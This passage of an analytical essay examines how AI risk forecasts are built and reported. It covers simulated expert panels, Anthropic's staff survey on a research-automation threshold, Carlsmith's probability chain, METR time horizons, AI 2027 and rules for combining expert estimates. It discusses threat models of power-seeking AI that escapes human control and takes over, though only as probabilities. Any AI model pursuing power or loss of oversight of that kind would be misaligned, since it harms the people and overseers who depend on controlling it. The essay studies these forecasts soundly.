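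Parry and colleagues also looked at the 15 people who best predicted the answers to 12 questions about the trial, in effect using those questions as seeds. These people initially gave a median risk of 0.18%, not far from the median of 0.3% for everyone. The middle half of all the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. So even with test questions unusually close to the subject, picking the best forecasters did little to settle how dangerous the technology is.

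### Language models as stand-in experts

The ransomware panel covered one of nine cyberattack scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling*. The full set needed thousands of estimates, more than the panel's nine members had time to provide, so the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5. They prompted the model to answer as five different specialists, such as a threat analyst or a malware researcher, and had a human expert check the results for implausible values.

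The simulated experts' probabilities for the ransomware scenario were within 6% of the human experts' on average. For open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. Errors like these compound when the estimates are multiplied, so if the figures for attackers, attempts and damage were all 70% too low, the total would be 97% too low. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the total risk were more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

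The human experts' answers were not always sensible either. One expert gave a value three times lower than the starting figure they were supposed to adjust, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. But the humans at least became less certain as they considered more capable AI, while the simulated experts did not and sometimes reported less risk from more capable systems.

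The results suggest that the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected damage fell in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The study gives two reasons for this. First, the simulated experts thought AI tools would sometimes hinder skilled attackers. Second, their ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the historical data, which left out the small chance of enormous losses and so lowered the average regardless of AI's effect. The team rightly doesn't recommend using its exact numbers for decisions.

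The scenarios are still useful for finding out where experts disagree, but they may become outdated quickly. For each one, the team also estimated the damage if attackers had AI that could reliably solve every task in both Cybench and BountyBench. When the study appeared in December 2025, the best system it cited solved 55% of Cybench. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 93% on the Cybench tasks it attempted.

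Lorenz has since tested simulated panels more thoroughly with Fritz, who also worked on the cyber-risk study. They hid an AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel other systems' scores and asked it to estimate the missing one. For the panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. These correlations are impressive, but estimating a missing benchmark score is very different from predicting what criminals will do. As with any seed question, a panel that does well on the test may not do as well on the real question.

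The comparison with human panels gave a less clear result, partly because the humans disagreed with each other. Two panels estimating how much AI would help someone write malware differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one of them, so its agreement with experts depends on which panel is used. On the ice sheets, the simulated panels' medians for 2050 under high warming were about half the human median.

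The opinions of five personas are also not independent. In one of the cybersecurity comparisons, different personas on the same model ended up only 0.5 points apart on a typical question, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.4 points. A small spread within a simulated panel therefore mostly reflects the use of a single model.

The best argument for simulated panels is that researchers can easily run them again. In one case, the simulated experts were asked to estimate the size of payments, and their briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim would pay and an average payment of $550,000. Four of the five experts in each panel started from the product, $165,000, which is the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the written reasoning, reworded the question and got much more sensible answers. Reconvening busy human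 experts would have been slow and expensive. Language models are therefore a good way to test a questionnaire before people see it, but a risky replacement for those people. Jackson and colleagues report that specialists at their workshop also worried about validity but strongly wanted the idea tested.

### When a company asks its own staff

AI companies also use expert judgement to decide how dangerous their models are, often with less structure. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Such a model could speed up AI development and make it harder to supervise. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability that the company could no longer use them to show it was below the threshold. According to the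 model's system card (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic based its decision about whether the model had crossed the threshold mainly on a survey of 16 members of technical staff.

In the survey, Anthropic asked 16 people whether three months of improvements to the tools around the model were more than 50% likely to make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the last five and reports that all of them had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. According to the system card, none of the 16 believed the model could meet the threshold. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision and concluded that the model had not met it.

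Anthropic had good reason to check, because some of the five had also said that the model probably could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. That is hard to reconcile with it replacing a researcher. But Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers suggested danger, and some of the other 11 might also have misunderstood the question. Under Delphi or IDEA, everyone would have had a chance to reconsider.

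METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found further problems. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a less than 50% chance, so if all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that the model was below the threshold. The questionnaire stated that it was one of the main inputs to the decision, and the table containing the key question described abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording could nudge people towards lower answers. It also doubted that staff could judge AI's effect on their work, because developers had judged this badly in its earlier experiments.

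Anthropic told METR that one of the five people contacted had never directly answered the question. The accurate result is therefore that 15 people thought the model had a less than 50% chance of meeting the threshold, and one gave no clear answer. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think anyone had been pressed hard.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, which limits its independence, but METR published it without redactions.

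Anthropic's staff know the work and the model better than any outside panel could, but they work for a company that profits from releasing models, and many may want to believe their latest one is safe. The company deserves some credit for publishing the awkward first answers, because outsiders could not have questioned the final ones without them. It also called the decision a grey area and prepared the sabotage risk report that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold, so a mistake in the survey mattered less than it might have.

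METR recommends a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option for probabilities below 1% or a blank where respondents can enter any percentage. Anthropic could also borrow from Cooke by asking staff to predict how a model will do on a set of research tasks before running them. Comparing the predictions with the results would at least show whose impressions of the model deserve the most weight.

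In another internal survey, reported in Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, one of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos the System Card*, argued that Anthropic was asking the wrong question about the results. A commenter took him to mean that the results were consistent with the model being a replacement, so they couldn't rule it out. By June, Anthropic could also cite external testing by METR to support its judgement that another model, Claude Mythos 5, remained well below the company's human engineers at AI research.

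## How much do model-based forecasts depend on their assumptions?

Model-based forecasts of AI risk either multiply a chain of probabilities, often supplied by experts, or extend a trend. In both cases, a reader can change one assumption and see how much it affects the forecast.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the risk from AI systems that seek power nobody meant them to have. He considered systems that can make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans in at least one area such as science, persuasion or military strategy. He split the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

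| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
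| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically worsens the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

All six inputs are judgements. Carlsmith called them unstable and said readers should hold them very lightly. Lowering each of the first five by ten percentage points gives a result of about 2%, and raising each of them by ten points gives 12%. Two people could therefore stay within ten points of Carlsmith on every input and reach results that differ sixfold.

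The result of a calculation like this is most sensitive to changes in the low probabilities. Raising step 3 from 40% to 50% increases the final risk by a quarter, while raising step 2 from 80% to 90% increases it by an eighth. A critic with limited time should therefore argue about whether safe systems are much harder to build, or whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent loss of control.

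Carlsmith tested the calculation by putting low and high estimates into every step, and the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He got a narrower range when he drew the inputs at random, because high draws at some steps tend to offset low draws at others. But he warned that random draws miss some correlations between steps. For example, someone who underestimates how hard it is to control AI has probably made the same mistake at steps 3, 4 and 5, and those errors compound.

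The number of steps can also bias the result. People are often reluctant to give a probability above 90%, and six steps at 90% multiply to 53%, while twelve multiply to 28%. Carlsmith tried a version with only three steps (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance, since he had deliberately made his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in six steps. In the other direction, the product is a lower limit on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen by a route that skips one of the steps. Carlsmith thought such routes might add a percentage point or two.

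Models of protection against AI have a similar problem with correlated steps. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) examines a model in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and destruction. He argues that for someone with no idea whether each layer will hold, the probability of destruction is higher than it first seems, because of how the layers are related. As an invented example, suppose four layers each have a 50% chance of failing. All four will fail about 6% of the time if they are independent, but 50% of the time if anything that breaks one breaks the others.

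### Can an average hide a mostly safe world?

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates accepts that such inputs are very uncertain and draws an optimistic conclusion. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, and he thinks we more likely than not live in a world where it is below 3%. He argues that means are misleading when people's uncertainty about conditional probabilities spans several orders of magnitude.

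Suppose there are ten equally likely possibilities for how hard AI is to control. In nine of them the chance of catastrophe is 2%, and in the tenth it is 70%. The mean is 8.8%, more than four times the risk in nine of the ten cases. Someone who hears only the mean could picture a moderately dangerous world, but none of the ten cases has a risk near 8.8%.

However, nobody knows which of the ten conditions is true, so the chance of catastrophe given what we know is 8.8%. If there were 1,000 planets, with 100 in each condition, we would expect catastrophes on 88 of them. The 2% describes the most likely kind of planet, so it is the wrong number for someone who has to decide how much to spend on safety before she knows which kind she lives on.

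Bates's figure is low partly because he used the *geometric mean of odds*, which reduces the influence of a few high values and gives 3.2% in the example above. When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Dissolving AI Risk*, one commenter asked what it could mean to average over possible worlds in this way. Another defended the method as a good default, with a number of exceptions, for combining the forecasts of equally well-informed people. This defence is reasonable when forecasters disagree, but it doesn't help much when one person is unsure which world she is in.

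Critics also objected that the essay varied the model's inputs but kept its structure fixed. Someone who thinks the model has an 80% chance of being roughly right, and that the risk is 20% if it is wrong, should put the overall risk at about 5%, however precise the model's own estimate of 1.6% is. Changing the structure can also lower the estimate. When one modeller allowed an AI catastrophe and a solution to AI alignment to occur in either order, the estimated risk fell by around a third. Bates accepted that his results depended on particular structural assumptions.

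His more useful conclusion is that if most of the risk comes from a minority of possible worlds, it is worth spending a lot on research to find out whether we live in one of them, whichever average is right.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Carlsmith's first step depended on a forecast of when powerful AI would be possible, which he based partly on investigations at Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked. Ajeya Cotra had written a draft report there in 2020 using what became known as "biological anchors". She used quantities from biology, such as the computing power of the human brain, to estimate how much computation was needed to train a transformative AI system. She then estimated when someone could afford that much computation. Forecasters have since turned to direct measurements of what AI systems can do.

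METR proposed the most widely used of these in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the time people needed. In a simple form,

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^*b*

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the system's time horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1 to 1, so the system succeeds half the time. If *h* is 60 minutes and *b* is 1, the system succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and on 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks. It is not the length of time for which the AI can work.

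METR then plots the horizons against the systems' release dates. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), the first version covered 170 tasks and 13 models. GPT-2, from 2019, could not do any task that took a person more than a minute, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in early 2025. The horizon had doubled about every seven months. METR calculated that if this trend continued, the horizon would reach 167 hours, a working month, between late 2028 and early 2031.

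The measurements become less reliable as systems improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. When a system solves nearly all of them, there are too few failures to estimate well the task length at which its success rate would fall to half, and one or two long tasks can change the estimate a lot. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The upper end is 3.7 doublings above the lower, or 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR then had.

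### From 16 hours to a working month

METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, at 16 hours or more. From 16 hours, the horizon has to double about 3.4 times to reach one month of work (167 hours). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Depending on which starting year is used, the horizon would reach one month about 660, 440 or 300 days after April 2026, which is early 2028, June 2027 or February 2027. All three dates are earlier than METR's 2025 range.

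The data can't determine which starting year is right. A more recent one better reflects current training methods, but it leaves fewer models in the fit and makes it easier to mistake a burst of progress for a lasting trend.

The starting year is only one of the choices. The table takes the 440-day forecast and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Days to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|
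| 16 hours now, doubling every 131 days | 440 |
| Doubling every 89 days | 300 |
| Doubling every 196 days | 660 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 390 |
| The AI must succeed 80% of the time (about 3 hours now) | 750 |
| Task length is the time a specialist needs, if that is a tenth as long (1.6 hours now) | 880 |

The tenfold difference in the last row comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam's November 2026 critique. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam estimates that a specialist in the exact subject might be up to ten times faster. Readers who care about replacing specialists, or who need reliable work, can expect to wait about twice as long as the headline trend suggests.

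These calculations also assume that each doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption. He found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models had to cross this easy stretch to reach Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 59 minutes. Some of the measured growth may therefore have been unusually easy to achieve, in which case a trend line through those years would overestimate later growth. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has evenly spaced units like those on a thermometer. If he is right, whether progress is "exponential" depends partly on the choice of scale.

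### Do the benchmark tasks resemble real work?

A computer can score METR's original tasks, which rules out many tasks that call for judgement. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks involve no other people or AI agents, that mistakes seldom carry a penalty, and that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample. He concludes that METR's chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace skilled workers. This goes too far, since a system that can't do tidy eight-hour tasks is unlikely to manage messy ones. But it is fair to doubt that success on tidy tasks will carry over to messy ones.

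In November 2026 METR published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. However, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

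Using evidence from work inside AI companies, Naam calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also argues that the real task length is growing much more slowly than forecast.

OpenAI's data support him on the level of the time horizon but are mixed on its growth. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to the middle of each range gives a rough 50% horizon of 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling every five months, which is within the range of METR's trends. But on the same curves the 80% horizon hardly grew, from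 about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October.

A curve fitted to two points is crude, and 80% lies well outside the success rates OpenAI reported. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved. Still, the calculation shows how both sides can be right. OpenAI's agents finish many more long tasks than they used to, but they may still fail so often on short ones that they can't be left unsupervised. A forecaster estimating how much AI speeds up research might reasonably use the 50% threshold, but one predicting when companies can stop supervising agents needs a stricter one.

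### How AI 2027 turned trends into a story

The best-known forecast based on METR's trend is *AI 2027*, which a small group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It gives dates for a scenario in which AI takes over coding, then speeds up AI research, and becomes superintelligent. The forecast relied on a timeline model, which extended the trend in time horizons to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive, and on further calculations of how quickly such a coder would speed up research.

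AI 2027 describes faster progress than its authors' central estimates implied. Their timeline model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, and co-author Eli Lifland personally expected 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, has also said that their timelines were longer than 2027 when they published. The title makes it easy to mistake 2027 for the group's central forecast.

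Much of *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) concerns the model's use of *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings take 131 / 0.1, or 1,310 days, so the horizon becomes infinite in about three and a half years. That date depends only on the first doubling time and how fast the doubling times shrink, so it would be the same whether the horizon now were 16 hours or 16 seconds.

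This curve is hard to distinguish from an ordinary exponential using early data. Starting from 16 hours, the two reach a working month within about 50 days of each other, but they reach a 2,000-hour working year 230 days apart (after 680 days for this curve and 910 for the exponential). Unlike this curve, the exponential never becomes infinite. titotal also objected that the model had no error bars on some of its most influential inputs.

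Lifland checked the critique for errors before it was published, and he released an updated model on 8 June 2025. titotal thought the update resolved some of the objections but not most of them. The forecasters replied that it is better to publish the least bad model available, because others can see the reasoning, criticise it and build on it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* broadly welcomed the critique but said titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

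A model can fit the past loosely and still be right about what changes next. Doublings could plausibly speed up because AI helps to build better AI. But if the past can't confirm the faster curve, the modeller has chosen it, and much of the forecast depends on that choice. The AI Futures Project has nearly conceded this. It now says that people strongly disagree about how superexponential the trend is, that this disagreement can lead to vastly different predictions, and that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to fully automated coding.

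### Revisions in both directions

The group's dates have moved back and forth since then. After it released a new model in December 2025, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group expected autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using it.

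In its next update, the AI Futures Project relied less on time horizons. It preferred to measure *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI. The simple version of the model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

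Estimates of the current uplift differ. A METR study measured 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4, though staff may overestimate the uplift. If Kokotajlo's other two numbers stay the same, the automated coder is 33 months away with a current uplift of 1.2 and 13 months away with an uplift of 4.

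The group also built a version based on AI companies' revenue, and all three versions gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for slightly more confidence. The agreement adds only a little support, because the same people chose the inputs for all three versions, and each version feeds into the same larger model of AI progress. The group admits that they may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift figures.

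The forecasters then adjust the model's answers by hand. Lifland pushes his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes. He did the same in 2025 and thinks it helped. Brendan, who joined the forecast for this update, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. These corrections are sensible, but they make the published forecasts partly expert judgement.

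The group also clarified that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Some authors had already been assuming this, but the supporting documents implied the opposite. If regulators or companies slow development and the dates pass without the predicted events, the forecasts won't have been wrong in the sense the authors intend.

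### Grading AI 2027

In the same update, the authors concluded that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. At 75%, they would expect an automated coder in mid-2027. Kokotajlo calculated that 60% would mean early 2028.

They judged that the scenario was right to expect AI to automate much of coding by early 2026. It put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the authors later estimated the gap at about seven. But the scenario also said that by mid-2026 China's government would have merged the country's leading AI projects and made computing power a priority. The authors think they would have heard if that had happened. AI also did not become a bigger public issue, according to the survey they had chosen to measure this, though they wonder whether they should have picked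 a better measure.

These forecasters graded themselves in unusual detail and published a spreadsheet of their estimates. But they chose the measures and dropped some predictions whose dates had passed, including benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, so an outside grader might get a different figure. More importantly, most of the predictions that have come due are about trends already under way. The scenario's most contested claims, about superintelligence and loss of control, concern events after AI has automated research. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace so far is only weak evidence for those claims.

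Other people have reached very different verdicts on the AI 2027 scenario. After about eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated in November 2026 how much progress had sped up at the company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concluded that reality was several months ahead of AI 2027. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Naam found that the original scenario overstated the length of tasks AI can do in practice by a factor of more than 100.

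These verdicts differ mainly because each critic assessed a different quantity. Zvi looked at the speed of progress inside one company, Naam at reliable performance on everyday research tasks, and the authors at a mix of measures. Research can speed up greatly even if AI does not work reliably on its own. Infobae reports that Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

Forecasts that extend the trend also depend on what caused the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. If AI is the main cause, each advance may speed up the next, which makes the faster curves more plausible. If the main cause is spending, the pace depends on how long investors keep increasing it. Lifland seems to take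 the first possibility very seriously. After METR's assessment appeared, he said he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*.

### What open code can settle

Fithian could test METR's assumption about task difficulty because METR publishes its analysis code and raw data. AI 2027's simulation code was also public. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, describes an outsider who had already run it with the chance of superexponential growth set close to zero, because that assumption looked suspicious. In both cases, the test narrowed a disagreement about the conclusion to a disagreement about one input.

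Rerunning a model can't show which value of an input is correct. Sensitivity tests also vary only what the modeller included, so changing Carlsmith's six probabilities won't reveal a route to catastrophe that his model omits. These tests are most useful for directing research, because researchers should try to measure the inputs that shift a forecast by years and needn't argue about those that barely change it.

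The size of AI's contribution to AI research is now an input of the second kind, and outsiders can't check the best estimate of it. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

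## How are conflicting expert opinions combined and reported?

Combining conflicting estimates into one figure requires choosing a rule. Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 90%. The median is 10% and the mean is 25%. The geometric mean of odds, which Bates used in his optimistic estimate, gives about 7%.

### Three rules for the same five answers

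To find the geometric mean of odds, an analyst first divides each probability by the probability that the event does not happen. The five answers become odds of about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.111, 0.333 and 9. Their product is 0.0000034, and the fifth root of that is 0.080, which converts back to a probability of 7.4%. Analysts use odds because taking geometric means of the probabilities directly can give chances of catastrophe and of avoiding it that don't add up to 100%. In this example, they would be 4.7% and 58%.

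The table shows what happens to each result when one expert becomes more extreme.

| Rule | Original answers | 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 90% becomes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 25.2% | 25.2% | 27.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.4% | 2.0% | 11.5% |

The median uses only the order of the answers. The two highest answers could fall to 11% and 12% without changing the median. This is useful in a large survey where some people answer carelessly, but it also gives a well-informed pessimist no more influence than someone who is barely worried.

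The mean is the right figure for someone who thinks that one of the five experts is correct but has no idea which. The most pessimistic expert contributes 18 of the mean's 25 percentage points, so if he misread the question, most of the combined estimate comes from his mistake.

The geometric mean of odds suits a different case, in which every expert is estimating the same quantity and is as likely to put the odds ten times too high as ten times too low. Errors in opposite directions then tend to cancel. However, one tiny answer can greatly lower the result, and a single zero makes it zero whatever the other answers are. At least one in twenty answers to ESPAI's general extinction question in 2023 was 0% or rounded to 0%. An analyst using this method would have to replace the zeros with a small number, and choosing 0.1% instead of 0.0001% would raise the combined odds by about 40%.

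The rules also behave differently when new evidence arrives. Suppose all five experts learn something that doubles the odds of catastrophe. Their geometric mean of odds also doubles, whether the analyst combines the answers before or after the news. The order does matter for the mean, since averaging first and then doubling the odds gives 40%, while averaging after each expert updates gives 31%. To make the two results match, the analyst would have to give more weight to the pessimists, who found the bad news less surprising.

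Each of these rules gives a result between the lowest answer and the highest. That is sensible if the experts are all looking at much the same evidence, but it can be badly wrong if they are not. Suppose two engineers both give a bridge a 10% chance of failing, or odds of 1 to 9. Each then runs a different test, and each test triples the odds to 1 to 3, so both report 25%. Any average of their answers is also 25%, but someone who knew both results would triple the odds twice, to 1 to 1, and put the chance at 50%.

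AI researchers have read many of the same papers and tried many of the same systems, so their opinions probably rest on much of the same evidence, and combining them risks counting that evidence many times. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* provides an extreme example. The paper put ESPAI's general extinction question to 241 models from 33 developers, and the median answer was 10%. It does not treat the answers as independent judgements, because the models are probably repeating published polls. Asking another 241 models would make the median look more reliable without adding any information about the risk.

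### When not to give one figure

The mean in ESPAI's 2023 wave was more than three times the median, but closer agreement between the two would not make either more trustworthy. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a study in which the audience of an event at Harvard answered an adapted version of ESPAI's question. Before the event, the mean was 50.5% and the median was in the 40% to 60% band. The two figures were close because high and low answers happened to balance in a self-selected audience.

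A single figure is least informative when opinion falls into separate camps. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the worried participants had a median of 20% and the sceptics 0.12%. Averaging the two medians gives about 10%, which is half the worried group's median and more than 80 times the sceptics'. A reader would take it for a moderate view held by many participants, when the main finding was how far apart they were. The same problem arises when people have understood a question in different ways, because their answers are not estimates of a single quantity.

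Reporting the quartiles keeps much of this information. In ESPAI's 2024 wave, they were 1%, 10% and 25%. The disagreement is large, since the upper quartile is 25 times the lower. But about three-quarters of respondents gave at least 1%, and about three-quarters gave 25% or less, so most rejected both the view that the danger is negligible and the view that disaster is likely. A median alone would have hidden both this modest agreement and the disagreement. Readers can still draw too much from quartiles, as the commentator Richard Hanania did when he concluded from these that the field can't agree on anything.

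Readers who distrust the median can try other ways of combining ESPAI's 2023 answers using Tom Adamczewski's code, announced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

### How a median becomes a claim about the world

In an interview broadcast in November 2026 on TVW, a public-affairs channel in Washington state, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median view among the researchers AI Impacts had surveyed as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", and added "if we keep building it". The institute believes that building superintelligence with current methods would end in catastrophe.

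He quoted the correct median, 10%, and hedged it, though he could have used the more frightening mean of 18.3%. But the survey's question also covered disempowerment, as Portfolio's own article notes, so part of the 10% may be for futures in which people survive.

Scher's condition also changes the meaning, probably in the opposite direction. ESPAI's question did not tell respondents to assume that companies keep building more powerful AI. One commenter on Hanania's article suggested that some optimistic forecasts already allow for governments banning or curbing the technology. If a researcher sees an 80% chance that development continues and no danger if it stops, her overall answer of 10% implies a 12.5% chance of disaster if development continues. Scher overstated how much of the median was about death, but he may also have understated the risk under his own condition. Nobody can work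 out the net effect from the published answers.

He also did not tell his listeners that a quarter of the answers were 1% or less, that nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, or that the replies were from December 2024. A fuller version, only slightly harder to say in an interview, would be: "About half of the AI researchers who answered a survey in late 2024 saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, and about a quarter saw 1% or less."

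After the 2022 survey wave, a claim circulated that "half of AI researchers" give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. In that survey, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, but only 17% of the 4,271 people invited responded. The researchers known to hold this view were therefore at most about 8% of those invited. The claim would have been roughly accurate if it had referred to half of the researchers "who responded" and had not narrowed the outcome to extinction.

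Some critics objected that only 149 people had answered the general version of the extinction question. The software had picked them at random, so their answers indicate what the other respondents would have said, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. This is a much less serious problem than five in every six people not responding to the survey.

Even careful reporters can leave out the response rate when space is short. Portfolio's article on the 2024 wave gives the rate and warns that the sample does not represent all AI experts, but the site's one-line summary says only that half of "AI researchers" put the risk at 10% or more. The word "half" can also mislead. When the median is 10%, at least half of the respondents gave 10% or more and at least half gave 10% or less, so a campaigner and an industry lobbyist could each quote one of these statements accurately and give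 their audiences opposite impressions.

Changing a verb can also make an opinion sound like a discovery. In their abstract, Saeri and colleagues wrote that their Delphi panel "judged" 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if society carries on as usual. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* opened by reporting that the panel "has found" a very real risk of international catastrophe, although the result was a summary of the panel members' beliefs. IDM did define catastrophe and explain the method, which many news reports would not. But it gave the figure of 18 risks without the business-as-usual condition. With practical safeguards in place, the number fell to five.

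The word "judged" can also mislead, because the panel's figures are averages. If eight experts put a risk at 3% and two put it at 50%, the average is 12.4%. A reader summarizing the results could then write that the experts judged the risk to be above 10%, although eight of the ten put it at 3%.

IDM also reported that an earlier tournament, the XPT, had put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%. That was the median among the XPT's AI experts, while the median among its superforecasters was 0.38%. A writer who attributes one group's median to the whole tournament takes that group's side in the tournament's largest disagreement, perhaps without knowing that the groups disagreed.

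### What to do with people who refuse to answer

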